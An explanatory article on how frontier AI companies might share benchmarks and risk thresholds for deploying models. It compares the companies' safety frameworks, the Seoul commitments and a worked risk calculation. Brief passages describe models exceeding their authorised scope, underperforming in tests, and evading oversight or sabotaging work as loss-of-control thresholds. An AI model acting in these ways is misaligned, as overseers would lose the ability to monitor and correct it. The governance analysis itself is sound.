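# Shared benchmarks and risk thresholds among AI companies: deciding together when a model is secure enough to deploy

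## What a shared deployment standard is and how the idea arose

A shared deployment standard is a set of rules that competing AI companies would use to decide whether a new model may be deployed and with what protections, based on the same tests and risk thresholds. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Deployment means putting a model to use, either inside the company that built it (internal deployment) or among customers and the public (external deployment). As of early December 2026, each company still makes that decision under rules it wrote itself. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

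### From training run to public release

A frontier model begins with pretraining. A large computer cluster adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) treats this simple process as the source of a model's intelligence, which other methods then harness. These include fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards its successes. They turn a text predictor into something that can answer questions, write software or operate a computer, and teach it to refuse some requests.

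A company usually starts using a new model internally. Some staff work with it, often on research towards its successor, while others test it. The company may then give access to selected customers or outside testers before releasing the model to the public through an app or a paid API, which it can monitor and switch off. Some companies publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 3, and after that nobody can recall the model.

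A company can stop at any of these points. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, moved the start of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It wants the time to protect its weights better and to improve alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions, and it will wait longer if that work is unfinished in January. OpenAI stopped at a later point, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training ends, during which it does not use a model that advances the state of the art to make the next generation more capable. Staff may use the model for safety and security research in that time, once it has passed internal checks. At the last stage, the US government has sometimes intervened. Axios'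 *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) describes two cases in which it restricted or delayed access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

A company may use a model internally for weeks before the public release that the word "deployment" tends to suggest. During that time, the model may have access to the company's computers and perhaps help design its successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a risk assessment when training of a new frontier model starts, when internal use starts, and at general release. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) focuses on the earliest of these stages. The information it lists for sharing includes how the company will monitor progress, capabilities and risks during the training run, and which outside bodies it has hired to evaluate the model.

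### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

An evaluation is any structured test of a model. For example, experts might try to persuade the model to help with a weapon, or a trial might compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. A benchmark is a narrower kind of evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule to compare models.

Policy documents often use "threshold" in two senses without distinguishing them. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker accepts. For example, a river town's council may decide to tolerate a flooded high street at most once in a hundred years. The council can't measure that probability directly, so it also paints a mark on the river gauge and orders the flood gates shut when the water reaches it. For an AI model, the equivalent of the mark is a capability threshold, a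 level of dangerous ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. Safeguards, like the flood gates, are any measures that lower the risk, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, restricting who has access or guarding its weights. Somebody has to judge which capability threshold will keep the risk within the accepted limit. If they judge badly, the risk can exceed that limit even when the safeguards work perfectly.

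*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, identifies shared features of the policies that companies had published by then. The policies require a developer to strengthen security for a model's weights and safeguards on its deployment as the model approaches a capability threshold. They also set conditions for halting development and deployment if those measures cannot manage the risk. The evaluations aim to bring out the model's full capabilities, which is called elicitation. Without it, a model that underperforms in testing can appear to be below a threshold it has already crossed.

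### Three meanings of "secure enough"

A company that calls a model secure enough to deploy may mean any of three things, and evidence for one provides little information about the others.

"Secure" may mean that the model resists misuse by its users. If someone asks for help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, the model may refuse, a monitoring system may catch the exchange, or the customer may never have had access to the relevant function. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether misuse succeeds depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

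"Secure enough" may mean that nobody can steal the model's weights. A thief with a copy can run the model without the company's monitoring or access rules and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, so theft also undoes much of the protection against misuse. The policies METR compared call for security against increasingly sophisticated attackers as a model's abilities become more worrying. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require computer clusters with tightly restricted access for its most sensitive training and use.

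"Secure" may also mean that the model itself stays within its authorised scope. Even when the user is honest and the weights are safe, a model using software tools to carry out a task may enter a system it was not authorised to access. Amodei links the risk of losing control to how carefully the developer trains the model, how well people can inspect its inner workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. This meaning has become more prominent in recent proposals. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing a first shared threshold to focus on "monitorability", which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains as whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Companies that signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, have promised controls to prevent models from entering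 digital systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

These dangers begin at different times. Weights can be stolen from early in the training run. A model can exceed its scope as soon as it has tools, which may be during training or testing. Customers can misuse a model only once they have access to it. A standard centered on release day would address customer misuse in time, but it would take effect after the weights could already be stolen and the model could already exceed its scope.

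### What the companies would have to share

Two companies with equally dangerous models will reach the same deployment decision only if they agree on which models the standard covers, how to test them, where to set the risk thresholds, and what happens when a model crosses one.

Companies can agree on a test without agreeing on the score at which a model needs strict safeguards. Suppose two companies give their models the same test of dangerous biological knowledge, and both models score 60. One company requires strict safeguards from 50 upwards and the other from 70, so the first restricts its model while the second sells to everybody. The common test still lets outsiders see the gap and ask the second company to justify it. But the first company loses customers for its caution, and OpenAI gives this problem as its reason for wanting shared standards. With a common threshold of 50, both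 companies would have to apply strict safeguards.

Companies would also need to agree on which safeguards to apply when a model crosses the risk threshold. If the standard only requires them to "take appropriate measures", one company may limit the model to a few vetted institutions while another adds a warning to the sign-up page. Companies could also agree on a threshold, for instance that no model may give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon, but test for it so differently that a model that passes at one company would fail at another.

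Pachocki's essay of 22 November 2026 keeps these parts separate. He suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as the basis for a shared benchmark. He also proposes that developers commit to common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date for it to take effect. Perplexity scores are also not yet comparable between companies, because companies cut text into pieces of different sizes. Davidmanheim points out that a naive comparison of scores would place Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's.

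### From the Frontier Model Forum to Seoul

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started with tests when they announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of frontier models, on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). In the joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, the companies aimed to enable "independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety" and promised an early focus on a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks. Members had to develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety. The announcement set no risk threshold and required no safeguards.

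It did define its scope, as models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, that excludes every model already on the market. The Seoul text of the following year is more workable because it covers models that "match or exceed" those capabilities. But both definitions depend on what the most advanced models can do at the time, so a model can drop out of coverage when better ones appear, even though it is exactly as dangerous as before.

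Thresholds entered on 21 May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul that the British and South Korean governments hosted together. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them all: the four founders of the Forum, along with Amazon, Meta, xAI, Mistral AI and others, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The promises, which UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives in full, were voluntary. Each company would:

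- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set out the thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them;
- describe the safeguards that would keep risks within those thresholds, including protection for unreleased weights;
- in the extreme, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold;
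- publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The companies thus accepted a common definition of the models in question and a common last resort, but not a common risk threshold. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, described the thresholds as those at which each company itself would deem the risk intolerable, and Tech Monitor reported at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of them. Each company was to make the choice itself, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate.

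The commitments also let each company choose what to measure. A company may define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. If one company bases its threshold on what a model can do and another on the risk that remains after safeguards, it takes a good deal of further work to tell which threshold is stricter. The commitments also prescribe no tests, leave companies to consider using outside evaluators "as appropriate", and let them withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a disproportionate degree.

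Some people who welcomed the commitments saw gaps in them. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said thresholds needed to be "interoperable". Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said other regulatory measures would have to accompany the voluntary promises. Before the summit closed, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, though they did not set any. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the thresholds would cover, among other things, AI help with biological and chemical weapons.

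By March 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and twelve companies had published a safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### The main steps of 2026

- **14 July:** Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, as Axios reported.
- **12 September:** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up.
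- **15 September:** OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
- **28 September:** Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed the plan's name from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).
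- **29 September:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, recorded.
- **9 November:** Seven companies joined a call from Paris for independent evaluations, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported.
- **22 November:** Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements.
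- **30 November:** OpenAI's leaders backed shared capability thresholds, and Amodei proposed principles for legislation.
- **3 December:** The White House and the Accord's signatories set a date of 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards, CNA reported.

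## How the companies' own thresholds differ

Before several companies can write one shared rule, somebody has to find out how far their separate rules already agree. METR has compared the published policies of twelve companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. The first element it finds in common is the capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes how the forum's members choose which extreme risks to cover and how they define thresholds for them. It leaves methods of testing and safeguarding to separate reports.

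The companies' frameworks share a basic structure, but their wording has changed since METR published the latest edition of its comparison, which it dates to 9 December 2025. OpenAI still uses the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that METR compared, but the other four large developers have replaced their texts. Meta published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026 with an introductory post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Google DeepMind followed with version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April, xAI with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) on 30 June, and Anthropic with version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 8 July.

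### Which dangers count

OpenAI tracks three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Meta also has three, but with loss of control instead of self-improvement. Google DeepMind covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain of AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, one for automated research, and none for cyberattacks.

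xAI divides the field differently. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the edition of December 2025, it sorted risks into malicious use and loss of control and set out quantitative thresholds. Malicious use can mean a pathogen or a cyberattack, so a threshold for that category does not line up with any single domain at the other companies. The June 2026 edition refers to the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

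Some of these differences come from how each company chooses which capabilities to track, before it evaluates any model. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 it stopped tracking persuasion, which did not meet these criteria and which it thought needed society-wide solutions. Google DeepMind kept a threshold for manipulation, though it calls the threshold exploratory. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

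The companies' thresholds also differ in how much harm they require. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Meta's first cyber outcome requires only large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss", and its examples include the comprehensive theft of a company's critical intellectual property.

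Even one company may use two definitions of catastrophic risk. OpenAI covers its legal duties in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and acknowledges that its Preparedness Framework may define the term differently. Anthropic also addresses the definition in California's frontier AI law in a separate compliance document.

### The thresholds side by side

OpenAI has two levels in each domain, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's main levels are Critical Capability Levels, and it has added lower "Tracked" levels in some domains. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, then rates a model Moderate, High or Critical by how much it could contribute to them. In the table, a zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about.

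| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | **High:** gives novices with basic training meaningful help to create known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. | **Non-novel weapons:** significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with catastrophic potential. **Novel weapons:** can replace scarce world-class specialists for a well-resourced team. | **Tracked:** helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. **Critical:** gives the same actors help that adds expected harm at severe scale. | **CB 1:** spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill. **CB 2:**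 spread of high-impact weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people. **CB 3:** biological weapons with novel capabilities. |
| **Cyber** | **High:** removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably hardened targets. **Critical:** develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal. | No threshold. | **Critical:** gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. | **Cyber 1:** much cheaper or easier attacks that cause mass casualties or significant financial loss. **Cyber 2:** automated exploitation of flaws that expert teams need a month or more to find. **Cyber 3:** fraud and scams at large scale. |
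| **Loss of control** | No tracked threshold. Long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards are research topics. | A widely trusted system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. | **Tracked:** understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control. | **Loss of Control 1:** people can no longer evaluate safety before deployment. **Loss of Control 2:** people can no longer monitor the AI in operation. |
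| **AI research** | **High:** equals a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher, against a 2024 baseline. **Critical:** a superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months. | Can replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. | **Acceleration:** has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates. **Automation:** can do the work of any AI research team at Google at comparable cost. | No separate threshold. Autonomous AI research is an ability that could lead to Loss of Control 1. |

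### Where similar words mean different things

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use "critical" differently. At OpenAI, Critical is the higher of two levels and marks a qualitatively new kind of threat. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level is the minimal set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path, so it is closer to OpenAI's High. Meta rates a model Critical if developing it further could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting. Because the second condition depends on safeguards and setting, the same model could be Critical for a public release and High for a release to a few vetted customers.

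The short labels can also mislead, because similar ones refer to different thresholds. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, use CB-1 and CB-2 for its two thresholds on chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 refers to novel weapons, while Meta's "CB 2" refers to weapons equivalent to known ones.

Suppose a model is no use to a beginner but can help a well-funded team of skilled biologists produce a known, highly lethal agent. Meta's CB 2 threshold describes this model almost word for word, but the other three companies could truthfully report that it had crossed none of their biological thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, and its Critical threshold requires a novel threat or a model that works without human intervention. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns people with basic training, and the other concerns novel weapons. Google DeepMind's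 thresholds cover actors with low to medium resources.

Thresholds based on how much a model helps also need a baseline. OpenAI compares the model's help for novices with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because 2023 chatbots gave people help that nobody had in 2021, the same new model can add less by Anthropic's measure than by OpenAI's.

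The mismatch is easier to see in AI research, where the companies give numbers. One of OpenAI's Critical indicators is a fivefold speed-up, meaning an improvement like the step from its o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress that AI has plausibly caused. Its worked example starts from a year in which more computing and better algorithms multiply the effective resources behind a model by 9. Two such years of progress in one year would multiply them by 9², or 81. On the same baseline, a fivefold speed-up lasting a whole year would multiply them by 9⁵, or about 59,000. A company whose AI had tripled its rate of progress would be past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's speed-up indicator. OpenAI would still count a superhuman research agent as Critical, regardless of speed.

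Anthropic also decided in July 2026 that its threshold requires the overall pace of progress to rise. If AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, the company does not count the threshold as crossed, however much the tools contribute. OpenAI's High level depends on how much a model helps, so a model could reach it while overall progress stayed flat. A system that did all the research work at four times the human cost would meet Anthropic's condition for replacing staff, but probably not Google DeepMind's, which requires "approximately comparable" costs.

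### What sets off a test and what follows

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and existing models when their conditions of use change, for example when it lets customers fine-tune them. It starts with automated tests. If a model scores above a preset level, the company's Safety Advisory Group may ask for deeper work, such as expert attack exercises or laboratory studies. The group then judges all the evidence together rather than relying on the score alone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, objects that this commits OpenAI to little, because the company leaves open which evaluations it will use and how much assurance it needs.

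Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, and it reassesses later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Meta has no fixed set of evaluations. Once a model reaches a certain standard in coding, for example, Meta would typically test it for cyber risks. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

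The companies' safeguards differ more than their tests. OpenAI requires stronger security for models at its High level, and in biology and cyber it also requires protection against misuse before external deployment. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which the 2025 text does not include.

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical threshold, using a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, on which higher levels protect a model's weights against more capable attackers. It recommends level 2+ for weapons, cyber and manipulation, 3 for accelerated research and 4 for fully automated research. Before an external release, a model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe in its intended use.

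For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it recommends that all developers do, and the two can differ widely. For novel weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections, such as automated filters and access controls, to more kinds of use. For the industry, it recommends security at roughly RAND level 4, depending on which attackers remain outside a common regime. It again recommends about level 4 for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, while Google DeepMind recommends level 3.

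Meta will deploy a High model only if validated safeguards bring the risk down to Moderate. In the previous edition, the *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a Critical model whose risk it cannot mitigate. The new version omits those words from the corresponding sentence. Elsewhere, however, it still makes further development of a Critical model conditional on validated safeguards, so the change may matter less than it appears to.

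### Who decides, and whether internal use counts

At each company, the final decision rests with someone inside the company. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without them, though the board can reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, they need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer decides, and a Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls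 the governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

A model that only employees use falls under different rules at each company:

- OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber abilities. At Critical level, in any domain, it requires safeguards during development.
- Google DeepMind requires safeguards for high-risk internal use when the danger is automated research or misalignment. For weapons and cyberattacks it requires them only for external deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough against misuse by its own staff.
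- Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater misalignment or research risks than those it has already analysed. Staff may therefore be using the model before outsiders read about its risks.
- Meta regularly assesses the catastrophic risk from internal use and gives the authorities a summary "as appropriate".

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would differ in how they treat a model that can plan and execute serious cyberattacks, and that company staff use widely but nobody else can access. OpenAI would require misalignment safeguards. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold would not require any deployment safeguards, though the model's capacity for stealth might. At Anthropic, the model's cyber abilities alone would not cross any threshold.

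### Can an outsider compare Astra with Opus 5.5?

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each classified a model under their own thresholds. OpenAI had given the first public warning about Astra on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after concluding the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI then placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and a staged release followed. The same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

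These labels don't show which model is more dangerous, because they cover different risks. Astra reached the top level of a scale for cyberattacks, while Opus 5.5 reached the lower level of a scale for weapons. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so Opus 5.5 would have the same formal designation even if it could break into hardened systems as well as Astra.

Readers also cannot confidently convert Anthropic's biological findings into OpenAI's terms. CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High level, because both concern people with basic training. But a model that falls short of CB-2 could still reach OpenAI's Critical level. It could enable an expert to develop something new, which is what OpenAI asks about, without being able to replace a rare specialist, which is what Anthropic asks about. OpenAI also counts a model that completes the production cycle of a regulated biological agent without human intervention,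 even if the agent is not novel.

Astra's label would not carry over reliably to other companies' frameworks either. Google DeepMind has a single critical level for cyber, so a model that barely reached OpenAI's High might receive the same designation there as one far beyond it. Meta might rate Astra High instead of Critical if it judged that restricted access could contain the risk.

The level a company reports also depends on its standard of proof. In August OpenAI made a public announcement because it could not rule out a Critical level. A company that required positive evidence of that level would still have reported the lower one from the same results. A capability label describes what a model could do, and OpenAI deliberately runs its capability tests on versions that almost never refuse. The danger to the public also depends on who can use the model and what protections are in place.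 A Critical model that a few vetted defenders use under close monitoring might do less harm than a lower-rated one whose weights anyone can download.

The labels don't include results from both models on the same tests or evidence of the safeguards each company had put in place, and an outsider would need both to compare the models.

### Whether the companies should harmonise

Harmonising thresholds would make them easier to compare, and the companies themselves give another reason to do it. Google DeepMind believes its security recommendations will work only if the whole frontier field applies them. A thief who wants a model with a given ability can steal it from the least protected company that has one, so a careful competitor's spending on security does little to protect society. Anthropic similarly argues that if one company pauses development to add protections while others continue,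 those with the weakest protections set the pace. A common minimum standard would address both problems. Several frameworks already allow a company to relax a rule when a rival does not follow it, so a company may not keep to its own published threshold.

However, separate thresholds are easier to revise, and Anthropic has revised its own several times. In 2023 it treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger protections. A year later it concluded that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not need them. It revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, and its automated-research threshold in April and again in July, noting that the latter "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the industry had adopted Anthropic's 2023 text as its standard, every company would have had to adopt protections that Anthropic itself soon thought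 unnecessary, and changing the standard would have required everyone's agreement. The companies have also learned from each other's independent attempts. OpenAI took its criteria for tracking a risk partly from Meta, and its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

This is a good reason to keep some variety, but it also supports harmonised measurement, because five frameworks work as five experiments only if somebody can compare the results. At present a reader can see that Google DeepMind and OpenAI chose different cyber thresholds, but can't tell which one caught a dangerous model sooner.

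The risk that companies will settle on the weakest text is harder to dismiss. If each company could veto anything its own framework lacks, cyber would be dropped because Anthropic has no threshold for it, and manipulation because only Google DeepMind has one. Biology would stay, but probably without the case of a skilled team making a known agent, which only Meta's wording covers. Taking the strictest wording in each domain would avoid this, but companies would have to accept thresholds they have considered and rejected.

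A more modest arrangement would let each company keep its own thresholds but require it to also report against one shared definition in each domain, with the same baseline and standard of proof. Anthropic would then have had to state where Opus 5.5 stood on the same cyber scale as Astra, but could still have revised its own policy as it learned. Outsiders could compare the models, but this would not by itself make anyone safer, because the companies could still agree on a definition that no model meets until it is too late.

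## Setting a common threshold

Companies that agree on what counts as a dangerous ability still have to decide how much of it is too much. They can base the threshold on the risk a model creates, on what the model can do, or on how well its safeguards work, and the Seoul commitments allowed any of these. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to deploy.

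### What each kind of threshold requires

In US aviation, the risk threshold is that failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can use component tests and a long record of flights to check whether a design meets it. Estimating the risk from an AI model's cyber abilities requires knowing how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed without the model, how much the model would help them, and how much damage a successful attack would do. Past incidents provide little data. Koessler and colleagues add that no single organisation holds all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about would-be attackers and society's weak points.

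A company can test for itself whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, for instance by checking whether the model can break into a well-defended network without human help. The result is much less uncertain than an estimate of risk. But capability is an imperfect proxy for harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. A company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may accept ten times as much expected harm from cyberattacks as from pathogens without noticing. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was.

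A safeguard threshold sets a standard for a model's protections, for example that no more than one in a hundred determined attackers may get useful help. To apply it, a company has to know how well its protections hold up against such attackers and what one who succeeds could do with the model. The same filter may be stricter than necessary for a weak model and far too loose for a strong one, so a safeguard threshold needs a capability level to go with it.

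The amount of computing used in training is easier to measure than a model's capabilities or risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues would use computing only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, because it is an even poorer indicator of risk than capabilities are. Hassabis has proposed using benchmark scores as the first filter.

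If estimates of risk were reliable, risk thresholds would be the best of these tools. They measure the risks from cyberattacks and pathogens in the same units, such as deaths or dollars, and leave companies free to find cheaper or better protections. A company that commits to a limit in advance will also find it harder to persuade itself afterwards that a bad result is acceptable, but it then has a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to have separate assessors each estimate one step of a biological attack, such as acquiring or releasing the agent, with none estimating the total. Koessler and colleagues still conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. An estimate above the limit might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests, without automatically stopping the release.

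### From tolerated harm to a capability threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. Every year, twenty groups each attempt one cyberattack on a hospital network, and each success causes $500 million of harm. Without the new model, 1% of attempts succeed. The expected harm is therefore 20 × 0.01 × $500 million, or $100 million a year. The model raises the success rate to 3% and the expected harm to $300 million.

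If the standard tolerates $100 million of added harm a year, the total may rise to $200 million, which corresponds to a success rate of 2%. More generally, the highest success rate the standard allows is

p + T / (N × H)

where p is the success rate without the model, T is the tolerated added harm, N is the number of attempts a year and H is the harm from each success. In the example, T / (N × H) is $100 million divided by $10 billion, or one percentage point. The model adds two points, so it is over the limit.

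To turn the 2% into a capability threshold, the companies would need a test that measures how much a model helps attackers, perhaps a trial in which teams attack a replica of a hospital network with and without the model. The threshold would be the test result that corresponds to 2% success in the real world. The companies could also turn the 2% into a safeguard target. Without safeguards, the model adds two percentage points to the attackers' success rate, but the limit allows only one, so the safeguards must deny its help to at least half of the attackers. If the next model raised unprotected success to 11%, it would add ten points, and the safeguards would have to deny its help to at least nine attackers in ten.

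The 2% limit depends heavily on the guess that there are twenty groups. For the same model with the same test results, the limit would fall to 1.5% if there were forty groups, because each percentage point of success would add twice as much expected harm. With five groups, it would rise to 5%, and the model could be sold without any safeguards. The model might also attract new attackers. If twenty more groups tried because an AI could now guide them, expected harm would reach $200 million with the success rate still at 1%. That would use up the whole allowance even though the model hadn't made any single attack more likely to work.

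Companies would learn only slowly from experience that a guess was wrong. Expected harm is an average over many years, most of which have no successful attack. At a 1% success rate, the chance of a year without a successful attack is about 82%, and at 3% it is about 54%. A first year without one would therefore be little evidence that the model was within the limit.

A common standard requires companies to use the same inputs to their risk estimates as well as the same limit. Two companies could both promise to add no more than $100 million of expected harm, get identical results from identical tests, and still make opposite decisions because one assumed five attackers and the other forty. Errors in the tests would add to the uncertainty.

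Researchers can at least make the guesses easier to inspect by breaking them up. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Charlotte Yuan, Evan Murphy and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, does this with Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones before it. Results from AI evaluations inform the individual points in the network, and the paper uses phishing as a case study. In the hospital example, an attacker might have a 10% chance of getting into the network, then a 20% chance of reaching the important systems, then a 50% chance of disabling them, which multiply to the original 1%. If the model triples only the first chance, to 30%, the overall chance of success rises to 3%. A critic can then dispute the 30%, and a hospital can see that better protection at the point of entry would offset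 the risk the model adds.

### Tiers and hazard levels

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a common format for their thresholds but lets them choose the levels. METR's (2025) template for companies' safety frameworks lists four main categories of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the Code asks a company to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, and the company may add risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so the company has to decide in advance what would count as more dangerous. It must then explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk meets its own criteria.

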